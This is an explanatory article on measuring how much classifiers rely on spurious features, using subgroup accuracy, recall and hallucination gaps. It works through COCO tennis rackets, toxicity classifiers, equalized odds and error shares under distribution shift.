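# Measuring a classifier's reliance on spurious features with subgroup accuracy gaps

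## What is a spurious feature, and why does average accuracy hide reliance on it?

A spurious feature, also called a shortcut feature, helps predict the label in a classifier's training data but is not part of what the label means. For example, people are a spurious feature for a classifier that detects tennis rackets. Most photographs of rackets also show a player, so the classifier can do well partly by looking for players. A classifier relies on a feature to the extent that its predictions depend on it. One way to measure reliance is to divide the test images into four subgroups, according to whether the object and the suspect feature are each present, and compare the classifier's accuracy across them.

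### Classifiers and their scores

A binary classifier predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a photograph contains a tennis racket. The label is the correct answer, which usually comes from a human annotator. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 and predict yes when the score passes a decision threshold, usually 0.5.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model with 40 correct and 10 incorrect predictions, which has an accuracy of 80%. Recall is the share of images containing a racket for which the classifier answers yes. A false positive is a yes for an image without a racket. Precision is the share of yes answers that are correct.

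Lowering the threshold produces more yes answers, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision therefore summarises performance over all thresholds, as the area under the curve of precision against recall. In the version that scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* computes (scikit-learn is a widely used software library), the precision P at each threshold counts in proportion to the recall R gained since the previous one:

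AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

All of these figures measure performance on one set of test images. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained or tested on and the data it is later applied to, such as when a racket detector trained on holiday photographs is used to sort a shop's catalogue.

### Rackets, people and the four subgroups

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) studied the racket case in detail in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They proposed SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), a method for finding a classifier's reliance on spurious objects and retraining the classifier to reduce it. They took ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with the objects marked, to predict separately whether each kind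 of object was present.

About 3% of the COCO images contain a tennis racket and 54% contain a person. Among the racket images, 99% contain a person. Plumb and colleagues write Main for the target object and Spurious for the suspect one, and they name the subgroups accordingly. The percentages above imply roughly these sizes:

| Subgroup | Racket (Main) | Person (Spurious) | Images per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
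| Both | yes | yes | 297 |
| Just Main | yes | no | 3 |
| Just Spurious | no | yes | 5,103 |
| Neither | no | no | 4,597 |

The presence of a person is weak evidence that a photograph contains a racket, since only about one in 18 photographs of people does. The absence of people is very strong evidence against a racket, since only about one in 1,500 photographs without people contains one.

A classifier can detect rackets more accurately by using whether people are present. Suppose a photograph contains a blurred shape that is 50 times as likely to occur when there is a racket as when there is none, whether or not there are people. The odds of a racket are then 297 × 50 to 5,103 (a probability of about 74%) if the photograph contains a person, and 3 × 50 to 4,597 (about 3%) if it doesn't. The best answer is therefore yes with a person and no without one. A classifier that ignored people would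 put the probability at 61% and answer yes in both cases, and it would nearly always be wrong for photographs that contain the shape but no people.

A test set drawn in the same way as the training set has the same subgroup proportions, so a classifier largely keeps in the test any accuracy it gained in training by looking for people. The person is a misleading cue only in Just Main and Just Spurious. Just Main is so small that a classifier that missed every racket in it would lose only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. A program that answered no to every photograph would be 97% accurate, which is one reason Google advises using accuracy only as a rough indicator, and only on balanced datasets.

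Recall does not help much, even though it excludes images without rackets. The classifier in the SPIRE study found 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% of those in photographs without people. Because 99% of the racket photographs in COCO include people, overall recall is about 86%, which barely reflects the lower figure.

Average precision hides the problem too. Plumb and colleagues tested the racket classifier on the original test distribution and on a balanced one, reweighted so that people appear in half the images with a racket and half of those without. In the balanced distribution, the presence of a person does not help predict whether there is a racket. The classifier's average precision was 93.9% on the original distribution and 79.9% on the balanced one. Rackets are equally common in both, so a change in their frequency does not explain the drop.

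Earlier work had already found that classifiers with high average precision can depend heavily on an object's context. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from COCO photographs and measured how classifiers' scores changed. Their classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88, but in more than 90% of cases it gave a higher score to the photograph with the mouse erased than to at least one version that kept the mouse and had another object erased. The tennis racket classifier also had an average precision above 0.8 and failed the same test in more than 50% of cases.

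Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, compared unedited photographs instead, which is closer to the subgroup method. In COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with extra labels, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. For the 20 categories most dependent on a companion object, a standard classifier's mean average precision was 66.2% where the companion was present and 24.5% where it was absent. These are worst cases, because Singh and colleagues chose the categories whose predicted probability dropped most without the companion. Average precision also tends to fall when positive examples are scarcer, so some of the difference may reflect how rarely objects such as skis appear without their companions. Plumb and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing plain accuracy within subgroups, which they do for images without the object as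 well as images with it.

Models larger than ResNet18 can have this problem too. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) divided images into the same four subgroups to test multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Meta's Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

### What makes a feature "spurious"

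In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and it arises by chance or because a third thing causes both. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on causation. Far more called a correlation spurious because it would fail to generalise to new data (126 papers), because it was irrelevant to the task (104), because using it could do harm (80), or because a human would not use it (53). Many papers gave more than one of these reasons. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition.

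The differences matter when someone has to decide whether a particular feature is spurious. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), spurious patterns predict the label in training but are irrelevant to the target. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, from the "tench" class of ImageNet, another large image collection. The angler is irrelevant if "tench" is the only label available, but would be a large part of the answer if the task were to say what the picture shows.

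Others define spuriousness by instability. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call such correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on predicting which algorithm will perform best on a given problem, makes the idea precise by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but after deployment it carries none. Bell and Wang argue that this kind of definition is weak because authors rarely specify which future data they mean. No correlation survives every conceivable change of data, so without some limit on those changes, every feature would be spurious.

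Whether a model's reliance on a feature is harmful depends on what people will use the model for, which can't be determined from the statistics alone. Shetty and colleagues also studied segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, and found that the labelling of flower pots often depended on the plant in them. They considered this reasonable, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can. They found that the labelling of roads and sidewalks depended in a similar way on the presence of cars, and called this potentially catastrophic for self-driving.

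A person near a tennis racket is irrelevant to what the word "racket" ordinarily means. Whether the correlation between people and rackets is unstable depends on where the classifier is used, since it would hold well at a tournament but poorly in a sports shop. Whether relying on it is harmful depends on the consequences of missing a racket. Irrelevance is the most convenient of these criteria for measurement because one can apply it before knowing where the classifier will be used. It leaves open whether the reliance is worth removing, and Plumb and colleagues note that it may not be, for instance when one is certain that the data will not shift.

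### Why correlation in the data is not enough

Even if rackets and people appear together in 99% of cases, we have to test whether the classifier uses people. Plumb and colleagues ran controlled experiments that show why. They took 13 pairs of objects for which every subgroup of the test set had at least 100 images. For each pair, they assembled training sets of 2,000 images in which each object appeared in half the images. To vary the strength of the link, they changed the share of images with the spurious object that also contained the target, from 2.5% to 97.5%.

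They then measured balanced accuracy, which is accuracy on the balanced distribution. A classifier that relies on the spurious object should lose balanced accuracy as the link gets stronger. This happened for eight pairs, whether the objects tended to occur together or apart. For the other five, balanced accuracy fell little or not at all, even as the share approached its maximum. Balanced accuracy is an indirect sign of reliance, but a separate test that removed the spurious object from images generally divided the pairs the same way.

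The same thing happens with text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They chose ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels, such as negation in the second sentence, and rewrote examples to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa's on six. Both models had the same training data, so statistics computed from the data alone could not have revealed this difference. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten.

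Under some conditions, a correlation does guarantee reliance. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that in a two-layer network the spurious feature inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The theorem covers a simple cue competing with a harder rule (XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The controlled image experiments used correlations that were less than perfect, so their results are compatible with the theorem.

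A classifier can rely on a spurious feature even when the true feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this for linear classifiers in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They traced the reliance to two kinds of skew, one geometric and one statistical, that the spurious correlation can introduce into the training data. They also proved that linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature in such tasks when both skews are absent.

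A classifier can also rely on a feature that has little correlation with the label in the data. Plumb and colleagues searched about 2,700 pairs of objects in the full COCO data and found 29 for which removing the second object changed the classifier's prediction about the first at least 40% of the time. One pair was toothbrush and person. People appear in 54% of toothbrush images and in 54% of all images, so the two are almost uncorrelated, and a search for suspicious correlations would have missed them. The same was true of birds and sheep. The list also included ties and cats, which appear together less often than expected by chance, so the classifier may use a cat as evidence against a tie.

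Surprisingly, a classifier can depend on a feature that, taken alone, carries no information about the label. The definition by core and spurious parts suggests one way this could happen, since it is based on what a feature adds given the rest of the evidence. Among photographs that show a thin, stick-like object, the presence of a person might well make a toothbrush more likely and a pen or a fork less likely, even if people are no more common in toothbrush photographs than in any others.

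## How are the recall gap and the hallucination gap calculated?

The recall gap is the classifier's accuracy on images with both the object and the spurious feature (Both) minus its accuracy on images with the object but not the spurious feature (Just Main). It measures how much more often the classifier finds the object when the spurious feature is also present. The hallucination gap is the classifier's accuracy on images with neither (Neither) minus its accuracy on images with only the spurious feature (Just Spurious). It measures how much more often the classifier reports an absent object when the spurious feature is present.

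### From subgroup accuracies to error rates

With Acc for accuracy on a subgroup, the definitions are:

Recall gap = Acc(Both) − Acc(Just Main)

Hallucination gap = Acc(Neither) − Acc(Just Spurious)

Plumb and colleagues' racket classifier correctly classified 86.6% of the images in Both and 41.2% of those in Just Main, a recall gap of 45.4 percentage points. It correctly classified 100% of the images in Neither and 99.5% of those in Just Spurious, so the hallucination gap was 0.5 points and all its false positives were photographs of people.

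The subgroup with the spurious feature comes first in one formula and second in the other. The reason becomes clear when accuracies are turned into rates of yes answers. Let Y be 1 if the object is present, S be 1 if the spurious feature is present, and Ŷ be 1 if the classifier answers yes. For images with the object, a correct answer is a yes, so accuracy is the true positive rate, which is another name for recall. For images without the object, a correct answer is a no, so accuracy is 1 minus the false positive rate. Substituting these gives:

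Recall gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0)

Hallucination gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0)

Both formulas now take the rate of yes answers with the feature and subtract the rate without it, among images with the same label. Each gap is positive when yes answers are more common with the feature present. More yes answers raise accuracy where yes is correct and lower it where yes is wrong.

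### The link to equalized odds

The recall gap and hallucination gap use the same two comparisons as equalized odds, an earlier fairness criterion. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed it for judging whether a predictor, such as one used to grant loans, discriminates by a protected attribute such as race. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of the attribute among cases with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means the two groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If the spurious feature takes the place of the protected attribute, a classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly when its recall gap and hallucination gap are both zero. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates, which means a recall gap of zero.

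Equalized odds compares the two groups among photographs with the same true label, so a perfect classifier always satisfies it and has recall and hallucination gaps of zero. A simpler rule, demographic parity, would require the same share of yes answers in both groups, whatever the true labels. A perfect classifier would violate this rule because rackets are far more common in photographs with people than in those without. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly for this reason.

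Fairness researchers have their own names for the sizes of these violations. *FairBalance* (2021) uses the equal opportunity difference, which is the difference in true positive rates, and the average odds difference, which is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates. For the racket classifier, these would be 45.4 and about 23 points. The average odds difference can be zero even when equalized odds is violated, because a positive difference in one rate can cancel a negative difference in the other.

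Equalized odds can also be desirable for reasons other than fairness. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use the example of detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the patient's sex also affects the image. Suppose the proportion of women changes among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, while pneumonia stays equally common. The classifier's average loss (a penalty for wrong or poorly calibrated predictions) is a weighted average of its losses in the four subgroups. If scores have the same distribution for men and women with the same diagnosis, changing the weights doesn't affect the average. The same is true of accuracy at a fixed threshold if both gaps are zero at that threshold. Both results assume that the distribution of images within each subgroup doesn't change.

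### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

The same problem occurs in classifiers that flag toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained such a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so it became a spurious feature, like the people in the racket example.

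To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity words into toxic and harmless sentence templates, which produced 77,000 test sentences. They then compared the false positive rate for each word t with the rate for the whole set:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The false negative equality difference is the same sum with rates of missed toxic comments. The two equality differences correspond to the hallucination gap and the recall gap, but they compare the rate for comments containing each word with the overall rate instead of the rate for comments without the word. They also add up absolute differences over many words, so the total doesn't show which words raise the scores and which lower them.

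*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses measures that need no threshold. They are based on the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The most revealing version, BPSN AUC, takes its positives from comments that don't mention a given group and its negatives from comments that do. For rackets, it would be the probability that a photograph from Just Main gets a higher score than one from Just Spurious. Its counterpart, BNSP AUC, would compare Both with Neither, where the presence of people helps the classifier rank the images correctly.

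For sentences with the word "homosexual", an early version of the toxicity classifier in Google's Perspective API had a BNSP AUC of 1.0 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The low BPSN AUC means that a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic one without it. A later version, trained to reduce the bias, raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.940 for a standard classifier, but a BPSN AUC of at most 0.825 for comments that mention white, Black, gay or lesbian, or Muslim people. The paper interprets a high BNSP AUC combined with a low BPSN AUC as a sign that a classifier uses identity mentions as evidence of toxicity.

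Plain error rates are easier to interpret, but they depend on what else the comments contain. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of non-hateful statements about any other group. The excess fell to 3.6 percentage points when the comparison controlled for wording.

### Why one gap is not enough

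A feature can affect misses and false positives differently. The presence of people mainly affects how often the racket classifier misses a racket, whereas identity words mainly caused false positives in the toxicity classifiers. Hosseini and colleagues found that a bird feeder could lead the multimodal model LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there. A test using only pictures of birds could not have revealed that error.

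Attempts to reduce reliance can also affect one kind of error more than the other. Dixon and colleagues retrained their classifier with 4,620 extra passages of presumably harmless text containing the overrepresented identity words. The false positive equality difference fell by 29%, and the false negative equality difference fell by 16%.

The threshold also determines which gap appears. Suppose a classifier scores every image 0.9 in Both, 0.6 in Just Main, 0.4 in Just Spurious and 0.1 in Neither. A person in the image adds 0.3 to the score, with or without a racket. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier finds every racket in Both and none in Just Main, so the recall gap is 100 points and the hallucination gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.3, it finds every racket but also reports one in every image of people without one, so the recall gap is zero and the hallucination gap is 100 points.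 With a threshold of 0.5, it makes no mistakes, so both gaps are zero even though its scores depend on people as much as before.

Hardt and colleagues give a stricter condition that rules out such cases, which is that the score itself must be independent of the feature among images with the same label. Equalized odds then holds at every threshold.

### What the signs mean

The gaps are negative when the spurious feature lowers the classifier's score for the label. Suppose a cat lowers the score for "tie". The classifier then misses more ties in photographs that also contain a cat, so accuracy is lower on Both than on Just Main and the recall gap is negative. In photographs without ties, a cat prevents some false positives, so accuracy is higher on Just Spurious than on Neither and the hallucination gap is also negative. Across the 29 pairs of objects that Plumb and colleagues identified,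 the gaps were generally positive for objects that tended to appear together and negative for objects that tended to appear apart.

If the two gaps have opposite signs, the feature does more than shift the classifier's answers towards yes or no. For example, a negative recall gap with a positive hallucination gap means the classifier makes more errors of both kinds when the feature is present. Borkan and colleagues simulated a case like this where the classifier was worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when they mentioned a particular group. People might have a similar effect on racket detection if crowded photographs were harder to classify.

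A negative gap can also arise when several labels compete. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested 89 models on 357 ImageNet classes. Within each class, they subtracted accuracy on the ten images with the weakest spurious cues from accuracy on the ten with the strongest. This difference resembles a recall gap, since every image belongs to the class. It was negative for 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", where the spurious cue is the body of a car, accuracy averaged 54.2% lower when the cue was strong. A car body is stronger evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes than for "car wheel", and each image has only one correct label. Moayeri and colleagues also found that many of the images behind the most negative gaps had doubtful labels or showed several objects.

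### Average gaps for rare objects

For rare objects, researchers usually prefer average precision to accuracy at a single threshold. Plumb and colleagues average the gaps over thresholds in a similar way:

1. Choose a threshold and calculate the classifier's accuracy on each of the four subgroups.
2. Calculate recall on the balanced distribution. Half the images with the object contain the spurious feature there, so this is the mean of the accuracies on Both and Just Main.
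3. Take the absolute value of the recall gap, and plot it against that recall.
4. Repeat for every threshold, from one so high that the classifier never answers yes to one so low that it always does.
5. Measure the area under the resulting curve. This is the average recall gap.

The average hallucination gap is the area under the curve of the absolute hallucination gap, again plotted against recall. Recall is measured on the balanced distribution because recall on the original distribution would hardly reflect the Just Main subgroup.

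An invented classifier shows how the average recall gap works out:

| Threshold | Accuracy on Both | Accuracy on Just Main | Balanced recall | Absolute recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above all scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 40 points |
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 90% | 20 points |
| Below all scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

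If straight lines join the points, the four strips under the curve have areas of 0.08, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01, which add up to an average recall gap of 0.27. The largest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when every image in Both has a higher score than every image in Just Main.

The main advantage is that the result doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. The imaginary classifier with four fixed scores had no gaps at a threshold of 0.5, but its average recall gap is 0.5, the maximum. Its average hallucination gap is still zero, because false positives begin only at thresholds below 0.4. The classifier has already found every racket by then, so those thresholds add no width to the curve. The average hallucination gap therefore mostly reflects thresholds at which recall is still changing.

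However, taking absolute values discards the sign of the gap. If retraining changed the recall gap from 20 points to −20 points at every level of recall, the average would stay the same, even though the classifier would now find the object less often with the feature than without it. Plotting accuracy on each subgroup separately shows the direction of the gap. Plumb and colleagues did this for rackets and found that retraining with SPIRE lowered accuracy on Both and raised it on Just Main, as expected if the classifier relied less on people.

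Borkan and colleagues proposed a measure that keeps the sign, the average equality gap. For rackets, the version for positive examples would be the probability that a random image from Both outscores a random image from Just Main, minus ½. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5. It is in fact the same area as the average recall gap, but without the absolute values. If B and J are the accuracies on Both and Just Main at a given threshold, balanced recall R is (B + J)/2. Leaving ties aside, integration by parts gives:

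∫ (B − J) dR = ∫ B dJ − ½ = P(Both outscores Just Main) − ½

The two measures therefore have the same magnitude whenever the gap has the same sign at every threshold. In the invented example, an image from Both gets a higher score than one from Just Main 77% of the time, which gives 0.77 − 0.5 = 0.27.

The signed average and the average of absolute gaps differ when the gap changes sign across thresholds. If the gap is positive at high thresholds and negative at low ones, the signed average can be zero. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier whose scores had the same mean for both groups but were more spread out for one, and the magnitude of their measure was only about 0.02. An average of absolute gaps would detect that difference but not show its direction.

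### Why SPIRE measures the gaps on unedited photographs

Plumb and colleagues calculate the gaps on natural photographs only, although SPIRE could fill the small subgroups with counterfactual images, for instance by covering the people in photographs from Both to make more images for Just Main. They use such images to retrain the classifier, but editing leaves traces, such as a grey box where a person used to be. If every training image with a grey box also contained a racket, the classifier could learn that grey boxes indicate rackets. It would then do very well on edited test images for Just Main, and the recall gap would seem to close, even if the classifier still missed as many rackets in real photographs without people.

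SPIRE balances the edited images during training to keep the traces of editing from predicting the label. The gaps are calculated on natural photographs, so they don't depend on whether the balancing worked.

Plumb and colleagues used edited images to estimate accuracy for only one classifier, which distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions and relied on brightly coloured stickers in the pictures. The data contained too few malignant lesions with stickers for a reliable estimate. They warned that using edited images might have influenced the recall gap.

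### Comparison with worst-group accuracy

Most research on spurious features reports a different figure, worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the subgroups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it the field's "gold-standard" in *Change is Hard*, but also find that it trades off against precision. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy and average accuracy as its two metrics.

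Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the case for worst-group accuracy in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They grouped data by label and spurious feature, then considered every test distribution that is a mixture of these groups. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy as long as the distribution of examples within each group stays the same.

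Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which waterbirds usually appeared against water. Its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. For a classifier of hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

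Worst-group accuracy shows how badly a classifier does in its weakest subgroup, but not whether the spurious feature makes a difference there. In the table below, the first classifier is the racket classifier from the SPIRE study and the second is hypothetical:

| | Racket classifier | Hypothetical classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Both | 86.6% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on Just Main | 41.2% | 41.2% |
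| Accuracy on Just Spurious | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy on Neither | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Recall gap | 45.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Hallucination gap | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The second classifier misses most rackets whether or not people are present, so its low worst-group accuracy has little to do with people. The gaps distinguish the two cases because each gap compares accuracy only between images with the same label.

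The gaps don't measure how accurate a classifier is. Hardt and colleagues point out that a predictor that always gives the same answer satisfies equalized odds. A classifier that answered no to every photograph would have a recall gap and a hallucination gap of zero, but its worst-group accuracy would also be zero.

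## How do subgroup sizes determine what a gap costs?

The number of errors a gap accounts for depends on both its size and the number of images it affects. The racket classifier has a recall gap of 45.4 percentage points and a hallucination gap of only 0.5 points. On COCO, the hallucination gap still accounts for far more errors, because photographs of people without rackets are about 1,700 times as common as photographs of rackets without people.

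### Counting the errors in each subgroup

Let π be the size of a subgroup, as a fraction of all test images, and let e be its error rate, which is 1 minus its accuracy. Then:

Overall error = Σₖ πₖ eₖ

Error share of subgroup g = π_g e_g / Σₖ πₖ eₖ

The sums run over all four subgroups. The table below applies these formulas to the racket classifier. It is reconstructed from the rounded accuracies and object frequencies that Plumb and colleagues published, so the last digits are approximate.

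| Subgroup | Size | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 images | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.97% | 13.4% | 39.8 | 59.3% |
| Just Main | 0.03% | 58.8% | 1.8 | 2.6% |
| Just Spurious | 51.03% | 0.5% | 25.5 | 38.0% |
| Neither | 45.97% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| All images | 100% | 0.67% | 67.1 | 100% |

About 38% of the errors come from Just Spurious, even though the classifier is 99.5% accurate on it. This agrees with the "roughly 40%" that Plumb and colleagues report. Because 99.5% is a rounded figure, the actual accuracy could be anywhere from 99.45% to 99.55%, which would put the error share between about 36% and 40%.

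The Both subgroup has the largest share of the errors, even though people are present there and help the classifier. Nearly all the rackets are in that subgroup, and the classifier misses 13% of them. So a large error share does not show that the spurious feature caused the errors.

The number of errors a gap adds is the size of the less accurate subgroup multiplied by the gap. Closing the hallucination gap, by making the classifier as accurate on Just Spurious as on Neither, would prevent 25.5 errors per 10,000 COCO images. Closing the recall gap, by making it as accurate on Just Main as on Both, would prevent only 1.4. The hallucination gap therefore lowers overall accuracy almost 19 times as much as the recall gap, although the recall gap is about 90 times as large. These figures assume that the lower accuracy rises to match the higher one, which retraining may not achieve.

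It also treats a missed racket and a false positive as equally bad. If a miss counted ten times as much as a false positive, Just Spurious would account for about 6% of the weighted error total instead of 38%.

### Large subgroups with few errors and small subgroups with many

The classifier's error rate on Just Spurious is 0.5%, which is lower than its overall error rate of 0.67%. A developer who looked only for subgroups with unusually high error rates would overlook this subgroup and miss more than a third of the errors.

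For this reason, it helps to report error rates and error shares together. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that shows both. The tool divides test data into a tree of subgroups and shows each subgroup's error rate as the depth of a red colour, its number of examples as the thickness of a branch, and its error share, which the tool calls "error coverage", as the degree to which the node is filled in.

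Just Main has the opposite problem, a high error rate that average accuracy barely registers because the subgroup is so small.

The hair-colour classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained is a less extreme case, with an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The smallest subgroup, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or about 0.85%. If blond men are equally rare in the test set, classifying all of them correctly would raise the average by only about half a percentage point, to about 95.3%.

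Later results for the same task show that average accuracy barely changes when accuracy on such a subgroup improves. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for standard training, 6.6 points higher than the earlier figure, and an average accuracy of 94.9%, only 0.1 points higher. An improvement of 6.6 points on 0.85% of the images would by itself raise the average by less than 0.06 points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

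### What happens when the sizes change

Suppose we apply the racket classifier to a new collection in which half the photographs of rackets contain no people. Rackets still appear in 3% of the photographs, and the classifier's accuracy on each subgroup stays the same. Both and Just Main now each make up 1.5% of the collection. Recall falls from about 86% on COCO to about 64%, the average of the two subgroups' accuracies (86.6% and 41.2%). Overall error rises from 0.67% to about 1.3%. Just Main accounted for under 3% of the errors on COCO, but now accounts for about two-thirds of them.

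Changing the proportion of photographs without rackets that contain a person affects precision but not recall. On COCO, the classifier produces about 258 true positives and 25.5 false positives per 10,000 images, so its precision is about 91%. If every photograph without a racket contained a person, there would be 48.5 false positives and precision would fall to about 84%, whereas if none did, there would be no false positives and precision would be 100%.

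The effect of a gap also depends on how common the object is. Suppose rackets were ten times as rare, but people still appeared in the same proportion of photographs with rackets and of photographs without them. The classifier would find about 26 rackets per 10,000 images and report about 26 that weren't there. Half of its yes answers would be wrong, although neither gap had changed. A hallucination gap of half a point is therefore a serious problem for anyone searching a large collection for something rare.

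### The gap as a rate of change

A little calculus gives the general rule. Let m be the fraction of all images that contain the object. Let p be the fraction of those images that also contain the spurious feature, and let q be the fraction of the images without the object that contain it. The reweighting formula for accuracy is then:

Accuracy = m [p Acc(Both) + (1 − p) Acc(Just Main)] + (1 − m) [q Acc(Just Spurious) + (1 − q) Acc(Neither)]

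Differentiating with respect to p and q gives:

∂Accuracy/∂p = m × recall gap

∂Accuracy/∂q = −(1 − m) × hallucination gap

The expression in the first pair of square brackets is recall, so recall changes with p at a rate equal to the recall gap. Likewise, the false positive rate changes with q at a rate equal to the hallucination gap.

The factors m and 1 − m disappear if we count the images that move as a fraction of the whole collection. Moving a fraction δ of all images from Both to Just Main lowers accuracy by δ times the recall gap, and moving the same fraction from Neither to Just Spurious lowers it by δ times the hallucination gap. Each gap is the rate at which accuracy falls as images move from the first subgroup in its definition to the second.

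Accuracy is linear in the subgroup sizes, so this rate is constant and the rule is exact for moves of any size. For example, making half the racket photographs free of people moves 1.47% of the collection from Both to Just Main. The recall gap is 45.4 points, so accuracy falls by 1.47% of that, or 0.67 points, which matches the increase in error calculated above.

The rule also limits how much a gap can lower accuracy. Moving every racket photograph from Both to Just Main would lower accuracy by 3% of 45.4 points, or about 1.4 points. Moving every other photograph from Neither to Just Spurious would lower it by 97% of 0.5 points, or about 0.5 points. The largest possible effect of the recall gap on accuracy is therefore only about three times that of the hallucination gap.

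Precision is a nonlinear function of m, the share of positive examples. If R is recall and F is the false positive rate, precision is mR / (mR + (1 − m)F). The false positive term appears only in the denominator and makes up more of it when m is small. This is why the same hallucination gap lowered precision much more when rackets became rarer.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) proves the rule for any measure of average loss. With two subgroups, the change in average loss is the change in one subgroup's share of the data multiplied by the difference between the two subgroups' losses. With more than two, it can't exceed the fraction of the data that changes subgroup multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest losses. The change may be much smaller, because it depends on whether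 the subgroups that grow are the ones on which the model does badly.

### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume a subgroup reweighting, a distribution shift that changes only the sizes of the subgroups. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, state the condition formally as requiring that the joint distribution of inputs and labels within each group be the same in the old and new data. They give the example of a medical risk model trained at academic hospitals, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where the group makes up 30%. If the model's error rate were 5% for the majority and 15% for the minority, the overall error would rise from 6% to 8%.

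The assumption is strong. Photographs from a sports shop would show many more rackets without people than COCO does, which changes the size of that subgroup. But if the rackets also hung in rows on a wall, the images would be of a different kind, and the 41.2% accuracy measured on COCO might not apply to them.

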